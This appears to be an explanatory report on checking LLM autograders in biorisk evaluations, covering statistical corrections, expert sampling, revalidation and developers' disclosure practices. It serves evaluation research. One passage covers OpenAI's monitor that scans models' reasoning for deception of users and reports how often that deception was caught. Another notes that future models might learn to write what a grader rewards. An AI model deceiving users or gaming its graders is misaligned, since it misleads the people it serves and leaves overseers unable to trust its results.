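| PPI++ with the best weight | 8 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the error-rate correction.

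### What the corrections assume

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the double-scored answers were drawn at random from the same population as the rest, and that the developer did not tune the autograder on those answers. The formula for the margin of error also assumes that the answers are independent. Both types of correction treat the experts' scores as correct, so neither can remove a mistake that the experts and the autograder share.

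Using a sample from an older model breaks the first assumption. Suppose the same pass-or-fail autograder grades an old model whose true pass rate is 20 percent. The autograder passes 42 percent of the answers, which is 22 points too many. A new model has a true pass rate of 80 percent, and the autograder passes 78 percent of its answers. If the developer subtracts the old model's 22 points, the estimate falls to 56 percent, which makes a very capable model look mediocre.

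The error-rate correction gives the correct score here, 80 percent. It works with any mix of good and bad answers, provided the autograder still passes 90 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the bad ones. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But a stronger model's bad answers may be harder to recognize, which would change those rates.

Correcting an autograder's scores with the same error rates for every model can make a comparison less accurate, as Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The study compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts from the grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that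 excluded zero. This happened because the grader distinguished good answers from bad ones much better for Qwen than for Gemma. The share of good answers it passed exceeded the share of bad answers it passed by 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, where 0 is no better than chance.

PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at about 15 points. Fiedler does not claim that every benchmark behaves this way, and on math questions the two gaps were closer. Even there, the correction with shared error rates put Gemma 9 points behind when the models were practically tied. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that lets error rates vary between groups of answers, but the developer still needs reliable information about each group.

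The safest choice for a decision about safeguards is therefore PPI++ with a fresh random sample of answers from the model under test. A correction calculated from another model's answers is better suited to a quick first estimate.

### Leaving room for error at the threshold

The true value can still be above a threshold when the corrected estimate is just below it. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that takes this into account. The test is meant to certify that a model's failure rate is low enough, but the arithmetic is the same if we count an answer good enough to help an attacker as a "failure".

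The test converts the threshold for the true pass rate into an equivalent observed rate. If the developer wants to rule out a true pass rate of 50 percent or more, the equivalent observed rate is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 60 percent. The test treats the model as over the threshold unless the observed rate is clearly below 60 percent. How far below depends on the number of autograded answers and on how well the developer knows the autograder's error rates. With 400 autograded answers and 100 double-scored answers (50 good and 50 bad), the observed rate has to be below about 52 percent, which corresponds to a corrected rate of 37 percent. This cutoff keeps the chance of clearing a model that is over the threshold to about 5 percent.

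However, this test raises more false alarms. A model with a true rate of 40 percent is under the threshold, but it would pass only a little more than a third of the time. Autograding more answers would help a little, but even with an unlimited number, this model would pass less than half the time. To reduce false alarms much further, the developer needs more expert scores or a more accurate autograder.

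### A limit on what correction can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if an autograder is no more accurate than the model it grades, even the best unbiased correction can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, no matter how many answers the autograder scores.

The proof has two steps. For pass or fail verdicts, Dorner and colleagues show that the autograder can multiply the value of each expert label by no more than:

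1/(1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the autograder's verdicts and the experts'. They show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the autograder agrees with the experts no more often than the model answers correctly. In that case, the formula gives at most 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2.

An example shows why the correlation stays low. A model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the autograder agrees with the experts on 90 of the 100 verdicts. In the best case, the autograder catches all ten bad answers and wrongly fails ten good ones. Its passes are then reliable, but only half of its 20 fails are correct, and an expert has to check which ones. Here ρ² is 0.44, so 100 expert labels combined with the autograder's scores are as informative as at most 180 expert labels alone. Any other split of the ten errors is less useful. At the other extreme, the autograder passes every answer, which still gives 90 percent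 agreement but provides no information.

The theorem applies only when the autograder agrees with the experts at least half the time and the developer chooses the answers for the experts uniformly at random. It also compares accuracy at grading with accuracy at answering, which makes sense only if the two tasks are about equally hard. Dorner and colleagues accept that larger savings are possible when grading is much easier than answering. In a related result for graders that give a probability instead of a verdict, the limit rises to 4 if the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model.

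A good rubric can make grading a protocol much easier than writing one, so the limit doesn't apply to some biorisk evaluations. For example, the theorem doesn't apply if a model passes 30 percent of the questions and the autograder agrees with the experts on 85 percent of its answers. Even where the limit doesn't apply, the saving may be no larger. The autograder in the table agrees with the experts 80 percent of the time on a model that is right 50 percent of the time, and the formula gives a maximum of only 1.6.

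Dorner and colleagues' experiments used older models on a multiple-choice test and a chatbot benchmark. With pass or fail verdicts, the maximum gain stayed below 2 except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. RAND estimates a thousandfold saving in the cost of grading an answer, but the saving in expert scores needed for a trustworthy average is probably closer to twofold.

### Which answers to send to experts

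A sensible approach is to have the autograder grade every answer and send three groups to experts: answers close enough to the pass mark that a small error would change the verdict, answers on which repeated runs or different graders disagree, and a random sample of the rest.

The random share is necessary because an autograder can be wrong even when its confidence is high. Suppose it passes 240 of 400 answers, or 60 percent. The developer sends 60 borderline or disputed answers to experts, who change 12 verdicts from pass to fail and 12 from fail to pass. The autograder and the experts each pass 30 of the 60, so the overall pass rate is still 60 percent. Nobody has checked the other 340 answers, of which the autograder passed 210.

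The experts now score a random 50 of the 340 and find that the autograder wrongly passed five and wrongly failed none. At that rate of one in ten, about 34 of the 340 are probably wrong passes. The estimated number of good answers is 30 + 210 − 34 = 206, or 51.5 percent of the 400, with a margin of about 7 points. Having the experts score 110 answers instead of all 400 costs $11,000 instead of $40,000, at half an hour per answer and $200 an hour.

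When averaging the experts' scores for the 110 answers, the developer should weight each group of answers by its share of the full set. Borderline and disputed answers make up more than half of the 110 but only 15 percent of the full set, so a simple average would give them too much weight.

Another approach gives every answer some chance of going to an expert. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024), that chance depends on the model's confidence in its own label. The method weights each human label by the inverse of that chance, which keeps the estimate unbiased even if the model's confidence is misplaced. But an answer with a 2 percent chance counts 50 times if chosen, so a few such answers can dominate the result. On three text-labeling tasks, *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) found that selecting purely by the model's confidence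 often produced wide margins of error, while a more cautious version was almost never worse than random selection. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) mixes in some uniform random selection so that no item has a zero chance of human review.

Dropping uncertain answers instead of referring them to experts can bias the result, just as dropping answers that the autograder refuses to grade can.

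The developer should report both the autograder's raw score and the corrected one, here 60 percent and 51.5 percent, with the margin and the number of answers the experts scored. The developer should compare the corrected score with a threshold. The raw score lets readers see how much the result depends on the correction, and a sudden change in the gap between the two scores suggests that something about the grading has changed.

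### When to validate again

A validation result applies to one autograder, one rubric and one range of answers. If any of these changes, the developer needs to validate the autograder again, but the amount of expert work this takes varies.

| Change | What the experts have to do |
|---|---|
| New grading model or prompt | Usually nothing, because the new autograder can regrade answers they have already scored |
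| Changed rubric | Rescore the existing answers if the change affects what earns points |
| Much stronger model under test | Score a fresh random sample of its answers |

New types of question also need a fresh sample. A stronger model is the easiest change to overlook because the autograder and the rubric stay the same. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained graders to pick the correct one of two answers to a hard math problem. The training answers came from models that solved 17 to 26 percent of the problems. Every grader did worse on answers from newer models that solved 42 to 50 percent, and retraining on those answers helped. The graders were also less accurate on questions they had not seen in training. An autograder that works from a prompt and a rubric may lose less accuracy, but a developer who refined the rubric on weak models'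 answers faces a similar risk.

Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a grader ranks models better than itself in reverse order of ability. Suppose the grader marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every model under test correctly answers all the questions the grader does, plus some that the grader gets wrong. Each of those additional correct answers differs from the grader's and is marked wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score. A rubric with the correct answers prevents this, but only for the points it covers.

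No source precisely defines "much stronger". A reasonable rule is to validate the autograder again when a model scores higher than nearly all the answers in the double-scored sample, or does better on the questions than the autograder would. Ellison and colleagues found that recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks. An old sample is likely to contain few good answers to those tasks.

Fifty new expert scores can be enough to reveal a large change in an autograder's bias. Suppose the autograder used to score answers 0.08 higher than experts on average, but scores the new model's answers 0.02 lower. If each figure comes from 50 answers and the differences between autograder and expert scores have a standard deviation of 0.18, the change of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.036, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the new model's raw average is 0.62, its corrected score is 0.54 with the old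 correction and 0.64 with the new one. With a threshold of 0.60, a developer who kept the old correction would have missed a model that is probably above the threshold.

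## What developers disclose about their autograders

A company that knows how far its autograder differs from experts can correct its scores, but outsiders can do so only if the company publishes the figures. OpenAI named the autograder it used for long-form biorisk questions and said that an expert had checked it. In its system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models, OpenAI did not report how many answers the expert scored or how often the expert and the autograder agreed. By September 2026, its main system card no longer included these questions, and OpenAI does not name a grader there for the open-ended biology tests that remain.

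### What OpenAI said about its grader

OpenAI's o1 system card of December 2024 describes the autograder in two sentences. The grader was o1-preview without its refusal training, and OpenAI reports "validating agreement with a trusted biosecurity expert". It then adjusted the rubric and the autograder based on the expert's feedback.

From this, readers learn which model did the grading and that at least one qualified person looked at its work, but not how many answers the expert scored, how good those answers were, or what statistic OpenAI used. If the expert agreed with the autograder on 18 of 20 answers, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 70 to 97 percent. If the expert agreed on 180 of 200, the range is 85 to 93 percent. The card's wording is consistent with either result, and with much lower agreement.

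"Validating agreement" could mean that the expert scored answers independently, or that the expert read the autograder's scores and found them reasonable, which is weaker evidence. The card mentions no further test after the adjustments. If there was none, OpenAI did not know how well the final version agreed with an expert. A single expert's scores also can't show how much experts disagree with each other.

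The same card is more specific about another automated judge. OpenAI had GPT-4o read o1's reasoning and answers for signs that the model was deceiving users, and reported that this monitor was 92 percent accurate on a small internal dataset. That figure doesn't separate false alarms from missed deceptions. On about 102,000 test prompts, the monitor flagged 180 responses. If it had wrongly flagged 8 percent of honest responses, it would have flagged around 8,000. So either most of its errors on the small dataset were deceptions it missed, or the honest examples there were unusually hard to judge.

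By the time of the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had replaced the monitor's accuracy figure with two more useful estimates, that 81 percent of its flags were correct and that it caught 84 percent of deceptive conversations. Readers can use these to correct the monitor's results. It flagged about 2.1 percent of GPT-5's responses, so if the two rates hold in ordinary use, the corrected rate of deception is 2.1 × 0.81/0.84, or about 2.0 percent. The card gave no similar figures for OpenAI's biology grader and described the biosecurity expert's check in the same words as before.

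There is some indirect evidence that o1-preview ranked models sensibly, even though it was grading its own answers and those of its close relatives, o1 and o1-mini. It often scored all three well above GPT-4o, which could reflect favoritism. But for the same system card, OpenAI also had 46 biology experts compare models' answers to long-form biorisk questions with answers written by human experts. The 46 experts preferred o1's answers for accuracy 75 percent of the time and found o1-preview and o1-mini similar to o1, while GPT-4o was only competitive with the human answers. Since they also put the o1 models ahead of GPT-4o, favoritism is unlikely to explain the whole gap. This doesn't show that o1-preview's scores were right, and a safety threshold depends on the scores.

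### A 2024 grader for 2025 models

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) and the GPT-5 card that followed repeat the two sentences almost word for word. By then the grader, o1-preview, was nearly a year old and was scoring much newer models. Keeping the same grader makes old and new scores easier to compare, but neither card says whether an expert had checked its grading of the new models' answers.

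Those answers were probably different. In December 2024, every model did poorly on questions about ideation, the first of the evaluation's five stages. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent and o3 with web browsing both scored above 20 percent on every stage. If the expert scored only answers from 2024, few of the ideation answers would have been good, so there would be little evidence on whether o1-preview could grade good ones correctly.

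Browsing also changes the information a grader needs. In pre-release tests, SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent gave more accurate citations than earlier models and drew on obscure publications. A grader that relies on its training and a rubric may be unable to verify details from such publications. It could reject correct information because the rubric doesn't mention it, or accept a false claim because it has a citation.

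This kind of problem had already appeared when ChatGPT agent took a test of general knowledge. The agent scored lower than o3 with browsing, and OpenAI investigated and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had revealed possible flaws in the grading rubric, such as where Wikipedia might be wrong. If a stronger model can find errors in the reference answers to short factual questions, it can probably find them in a rubric for a long protocol too.

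The card also contains a good example of how to report a change of grader. In one sentence about a test in several languages, OpenAI said that it had made the grader stricter since testing an earlier product, deep research, and that deep research would score around 3 percent lower under the new grader. This keeps readers from mistaking the change of grader for a change in the models.

The confidence intervals in these cards don't account for grading errors. OpenAI calculates them by resampling a model's attempts at each problem, and warns that this method can understate uncertainty for small datasets.

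Grading mistakes by o1-preview probably had little effect on the releases of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability to both as a precaution, without definitive evidence that either could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, so low scores from an overly strict grader could not have kept the safeguards off. Such mistakes would matter much more if OpenAI used a low score as a reason to remove the safeguards.

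### After GPT-5

OpenAI appears to have stopped using the long-form questions, or at least stopped reporting them as a main result. They are missing from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September. They are also not one of the two evaluations that the card lists as being retired, so OpenAI had probably dropped them earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from October, has no heading for them, and they are not among the new biology tests that Turner (2026) quotes from the November card in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

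OpenAI now uses four tests to help judge whether a model has High biological capability. Two are multiple-choice, and the other two, the open-ended version of ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, require short written answers about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about 52 protocols that scientists had used themselves. OpenAI describes who wrote and reviewed the questions and how many experts took each test (19 for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench), but it doesn't say whether people or a model graded the answers.

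Grading errors could change the ProtocolQA result. After OpenAI counted refusals as successes, GPT-6 Astra scored 45.4 percent, below the threshold of 54 percent. On 108 questions, that is 49 successes, ten fewer than it needed. If the grader wrongly failed ten answers and wrongly passed none, the model's true score was above the threshold. The threshold was set from human experts' results, so it also matters whether the same grader scored them. If people graded the experts generously and a model graded GPT-6 Astra strictly, the comparison would be unfair.

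The result did not change the safeguards, because Astra exceeded the thresholds on the other three tests and OpenAI treated it as High. High has become the usual rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in that family High, including the smallest. The question for a new model is usually whether it reaches the next level, "Critical". OpenAI now assesses this mainly with tests that don't need a language model as grader. In one, the model predicts how changes to a human protein affect its function, and a script compares the predictions with unpublished laboratory measurements.

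OpenAI retired one of its older tests, which asked models to design DNA sequences that certain proteins would bind and used another computer model, BPNet, to score the designs. OpenAI explained that the test measured improvement against BPNet's predictions without establishing that the designs would work in a real experiment, and that a stronger model might be copying BPNet's mistakes. A language model that grades protocols has the same weakness unless someone has compared its scores with experts' judgments or laboratory results.

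The November release continued the move towards experimental data. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations behind its High and Critical ratings from "additional informational assessments". According to Turner, one new test uses 21 private experimental results from seven academics and has the model estimate how likely each experiment is to support a hypothesis. Software can score these estimates. Another test, EUREKA-Bench, has models invent methods for computational biology and grades each method's novelty separately from how well it works. Novelty has no answer key, and the passage Turner quotes leaves unclear who or what grades it.

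### Other developers and outside testers

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's questions is a set of long-form virology tasks that SecureBio helped develop. They test whether a model can help people with little expertise carry out the main steps of work on a biological threat. Anthropic used a threshold of 0.80 for these tasks in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. That November, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight companies, still listed them among the tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

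Publishing a threshold helps readers, but they also need to know how accurate the scoring is near it. Scores on similar tasks can come close to 0.80. The GPT-5 card reports SecureBio's results on Pelagic, a long-form exercise in plasmid design for virology, where GPT-5 scored 0.825 and o3 scored 0.830. Anthropic's 0.80 threshold doesn't apply to that exercise, but if the grader were 0.04 too lenient, both correct scores would be below 0.80.

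Anthropic also ran a controlled trial in which people, some of them with help from Claude, wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Its grades are evidence about how much Claude helped the participants, but not about the accuracy of automated scoring in Anthropic's other tests. To judge the human grading, readers would need to know, for example, how many people read each plan, whether they knew who had used Claude, and how often they agreed. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives this trial as an example of valuable evidence that is less useful if outsiders can't examine the method.

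In some cases readers can't tell whether a test needs a human or model grader. The Opus 4 card includes a private set of 33 questions, supplied by Deloitte, about biological weapons and how to make them. According to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, the card doesn't make clear whether the questions are precise, with clear criteria for success, or open-ended.

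Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro largely avoids the problem, because its chemical and biological benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. Its main gap is that it compares Gemini only with older Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Some other companies, which Reed and colleagues don't name, had published no report on their flagship model or had included too little about these tests for a useful comparison.

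Outside testers have reason to be more open than developers, since they have no product to defend. But SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a public summary, doesn't specify who or what grades World Class Biology, SecureBio's set of open-ended questions with rubrics. It does describe when SecureBio got access to the model, which versions it tested and how it treated refusals, and it refers readers to a longer technical report for its methods.

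That information would help explain why scores on SecureBio's World Class Biology have fallen. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, the score dropped from 67.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 61.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower again. The newer models may be less accurate on these specialized topics. But if a model grades the answers, the lower scores may instead result from a change in how the newer models write. Experts could distinguish between these explanations by scoring a sample of each model's answers.

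SecureBio and OpenAI also treat refusals by the model under test differently. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the score, while OpenAI reports one score that counts refusals as failures and another that counts them as successes. On TroubleshootingBench, GPT-6 Astra's two scores were 48.4 percent and 63.5 percent, respectively. SecureBio's method would give about 57 percent. All three figures are legitimate, and readers can convert between them because OpenAI published both of its scores. Developers could likewise publish an autograder's raw score alongside a score corrected with experts' help.

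### What the STREAM standard asks for

STREAM came out in August 2025, after consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, and three are about autograders:

| Question | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Which model graded the answers? | Name the model | Also describe any fine-tuning or other changes |
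| How did it grade them? | Briefly describe the rubric, the instructions and how it judged answers | Also give an example prompt, and say how many times it ran and how the scores were combined |
| Did anyone check it? | Say whether experts, another autograder or nobody did, and give the experts' number and qualifications | Also give an agreement statistic, and say whether the check covered all the answers or a sample |

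Another criterion is whether the report explains how the developer wrote the rubric and checked its quality. Developers can redact the sensitive parts of a prompt. They can also leave hazardous details out of the report without losing credit if an independent body sees the details and confirms in a statement that it has.

OpenAI's two sentences would probably do well on the first question because they include the model's name, o1-preview, and the version used. They include little detail about how it graded. For the third question, they mention one expert and vaguely describe that person's qualifications, which might be enough for the minimum credit. They can't get full credit without an agreement statistic.

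Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. In OpenAI's o3 report, the long-form biorisk questions met 8 of 22 applicable criteria at least partly, compared with 11 of 20 for open-ended ProtocolQA. No evaluation in the Opus 4 report met more than 11 criteria, and none in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met more than 5. Combining the best example of each practice from across the reports would earn at least partial credit on 16 of 23 criteria, so a company could improve its reporting a great deal by copying its competitors' practices.

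All three authors also helped to write STREAM, so they were judging companies by their own standard. They reduced the risk of bias by having two people independently assess most evaluations and discuss disagreements, and by sending the verdicts to the companies for comment. The reports predate the standard, so a low score doesn't mean that a company ignored it. Reed and colleagues picked comparatively detailed reports, and had the impression that reporting had become more detailed.

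STREAM's sample text for the third question doesn't establish whether the autograder is too lenient. In it, three microbiologists independently graded a random 192 of 1,920 responses. Their rank correlation with the autograder averaged about 0.8, and they reported no egregious errors. A developer who published this would tell readers far more than any of OpenAI's cards did. But rank correlation doesn't measure leniency, and a lenient autograder could make a model that is safely below a threshold appear to be above it.

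The standard also doesn't require developers to disclose whether they tuned the autograder on the answers used to check it. A developer who had done so could still get full credit, as could one who did no validation but briefly explained why. This fits STREAM's purpose, which is to assess reporting rather than the quality of the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* says a report can comply with the standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed, as long as readers have enough information to notice. To notice flaws in an autograder, readers would also need the signed bias and a statement about tuning.

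### What outside critics want

The broader complaint is that safety reports look like scientific papers but don't meet the same standards, often omitting basic methods or relying on private tests with little documentation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* compares the risk to cases in other industries where companies reassured the public with flawed or selective evidence, such as Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests. It doesn't accuse AI companies of doing this, and nothing in the published cards suggests that OpenAI tampered with its biology grading. The comparison is better understood as a reason to set rules before a company has a strong incentive to hide a bad result.

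Even honest scoring choices can hide progress between models. The o3 report used a version of SecureBio's virology test in which models choose one correct answer, and both o1 and o3 scored 59 percent. When SecureBio later required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format had reached its ceiling. An autograder that gives nearly full marks to any competent protocol could hide progress in the same way, and outsiders could not tell without experts' scores for some of the best answers.

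Critics also want more experts involved, which the outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 wanted too. If a company published how many experts checked its autograder, readers could see whether it had responded. But having many experts is not enough if they scored only easy answers, so the company should also publish how many answers they scored and the range of scores.

### The case for secrecy

The best argument for disclosing little about an autograder is that details of a biological test can help someone do harm. A full rubric lists what a workable protocol must contain. Experts' comments explain why a particular attempt would fail. An attacker could use a list of the rubric items on which models do badly to decide which parts of a chatbot's advice to check. Even a general description of the test's topics can draw attention to a dangerous idea.

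Testers also have to protect the tests from the companies they evaluate. SecureBio reports only summary results and bans companies from training on its evaluations. If a grading prompt became public, it could end up in the training data of future models, which might learn to write what the grader rewards. Developers may also have commercial reasons to keep their methods private.

Short deadlines and the need to protect experts' privacy can also limit expert grading and what developers disclose about it. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered its final report on November 13. A new round of expert grading would be hard to fit into those 18 days alongside the other tests. Few people have worked with the most dangerous pathogens, so a precise description of an expert's career could reveal who they are. STREAM lets developers leave out such details.

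These are good reasons to withhold questions, rubrics, answers and experts' comments, but they hardly apply to a count of answers or an average error, since nobody can reconstruct a protocol from knowing that an autograder scores 0.4 points too high. OpenAI's system cards up to GPT-5 reported models' performance on each of the five stages, and adding the grader's average error for each stage would have revealed little more. The companies can also have experts score answers between releases, then check a smaller sample of each new model's answers.

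In a much more sensitive case, OpenAI published a conclusion while keeping the underlying material secret. It asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous ideas out of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. The experts worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group, but OpenAI published their overall verdict, quoted by Turner, that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". A statistic on how closely an autograder agrees with human experts would reveal less than that verdict.

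RAND followed the same principle in its work on autograders, withholding its sensitive biology rubrics but publishing errors for every model and method, along with the code. The report's summary gives normalized mean absolute errors of 9 to 25 percentage points, although some individual results fall outside that range. An earlier RAND report, by Persaud and colleagues, lists among its key takeaways that the autograder "reaches parity with human experts". That takeaway gives no figure for the agreement, so readers can't judge from it how close to parity the grader came.

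OpenAI has been far more open about grading in medicine than in biosecurity. It released the physicians' verdicts for HealthBench, which it could publish along with the results because they are not hazardous. In biosecurity, publishing the results without the underlying data would still be a large improvement.

### What a developer could publish

A developer could safely publish the following about almost any biorisk autograder:

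- the exact grading model, whether it had refusal training, and how many times it ran on each answer
- the number of experts, their general field, and whether they worked on the rubric
- the number of answers they scored, how the developer chose them, which models wrote them, and whether the developer had used them for tuning
- the normalized mean absolute error, the signed bias, and the same error between pairs of experts
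- wrong passes and wrong fails at the threshold
- the results of a planted-error test, as counts without a description of the faults
- the number of answers the autograder refused to grade
- the model's average score before and after correction.

Publishing results for individual rubric items requires more care, because they could show which steps are hardest to get right. An outside body, such as a government institute, could review these results, the rubric and the grading prompt, and publish a short statement that the summary is accurate.

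Developers publish much less information than this list covers, as the table shows. The table also includes OpenAI's deception monitor, RAND's grader and STREAM's sample text for comparison.

| Evaluation | What graded it | Who checked the autograder | Answers checked | Agreement published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-form biorisk questions (o1 to GPT-5) | o1-preview without refusal training | One biosecurity expert | Not stated | None |
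| OpenAI, open-ended ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench (GPT-6 Astra) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| OpenAI, deception monitor (GPT-5) | A language model | OpenAI, on an internal dataset | Not stated | Precision 81%, recall 84% |
| Anthropic, weapon acquisition trial (Opus 4) | Deloitte | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Google DeepMind, biology benchmarks (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Answer key | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
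| SecureBio, World Class Biology (summary for GPT-6.2 Astra) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| RAND, BioTAQ with a single rubric | GPT-4.1 | Three biologists | 48 | Normalized error 0.120 |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)*, sample text | A fine-tuned model | Three microbiologists | 192 of 1,920 | Rank correlation about 0.8 |

Everything on the list fits into one paragraph of a system card. In this example, the developer and all the numbers are invented:

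> Our autograder is Model N without refusal training. It scored the new model's 600 answers to 24 long-form questions on a scale of 0 to 10, and we took the median of five runs. Three virologists with doctorates checked it on 120 of these answers, five chosen at random for each question. We had not used these 120 answers to tune the rubric or the prompt, and one of the virologists had no part in writing the rubric. Two of the virologists scored each answer without seeing each other's scores or the autograder's. The autograder's normalized mean absolute error was 0.12 against the experts' average, compared with 0.10 between pairs of experts. Its scores averaged 0.4 points too high (95 percent interval 0.1 to 0.7). At the pass mark of 7, it wrongly passed 11 of the 120 answers and wrongly failed 3. In a separate test, it found 19 of 30 planted fatal faults and raised 2 false alarms on 30 sound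 protocols, while the experts found 27 and raised 1. It refused to grade 4 of the 600 answers, so an expert scored those. The new model's average score was 5.9 before correction and 5.5 after, with a margin of error of 0.4. We set a threshold of 6 before testing. An outside institute has read the rubric, the grading prompt and the experts' comments, and confirms that this summary is accurate.
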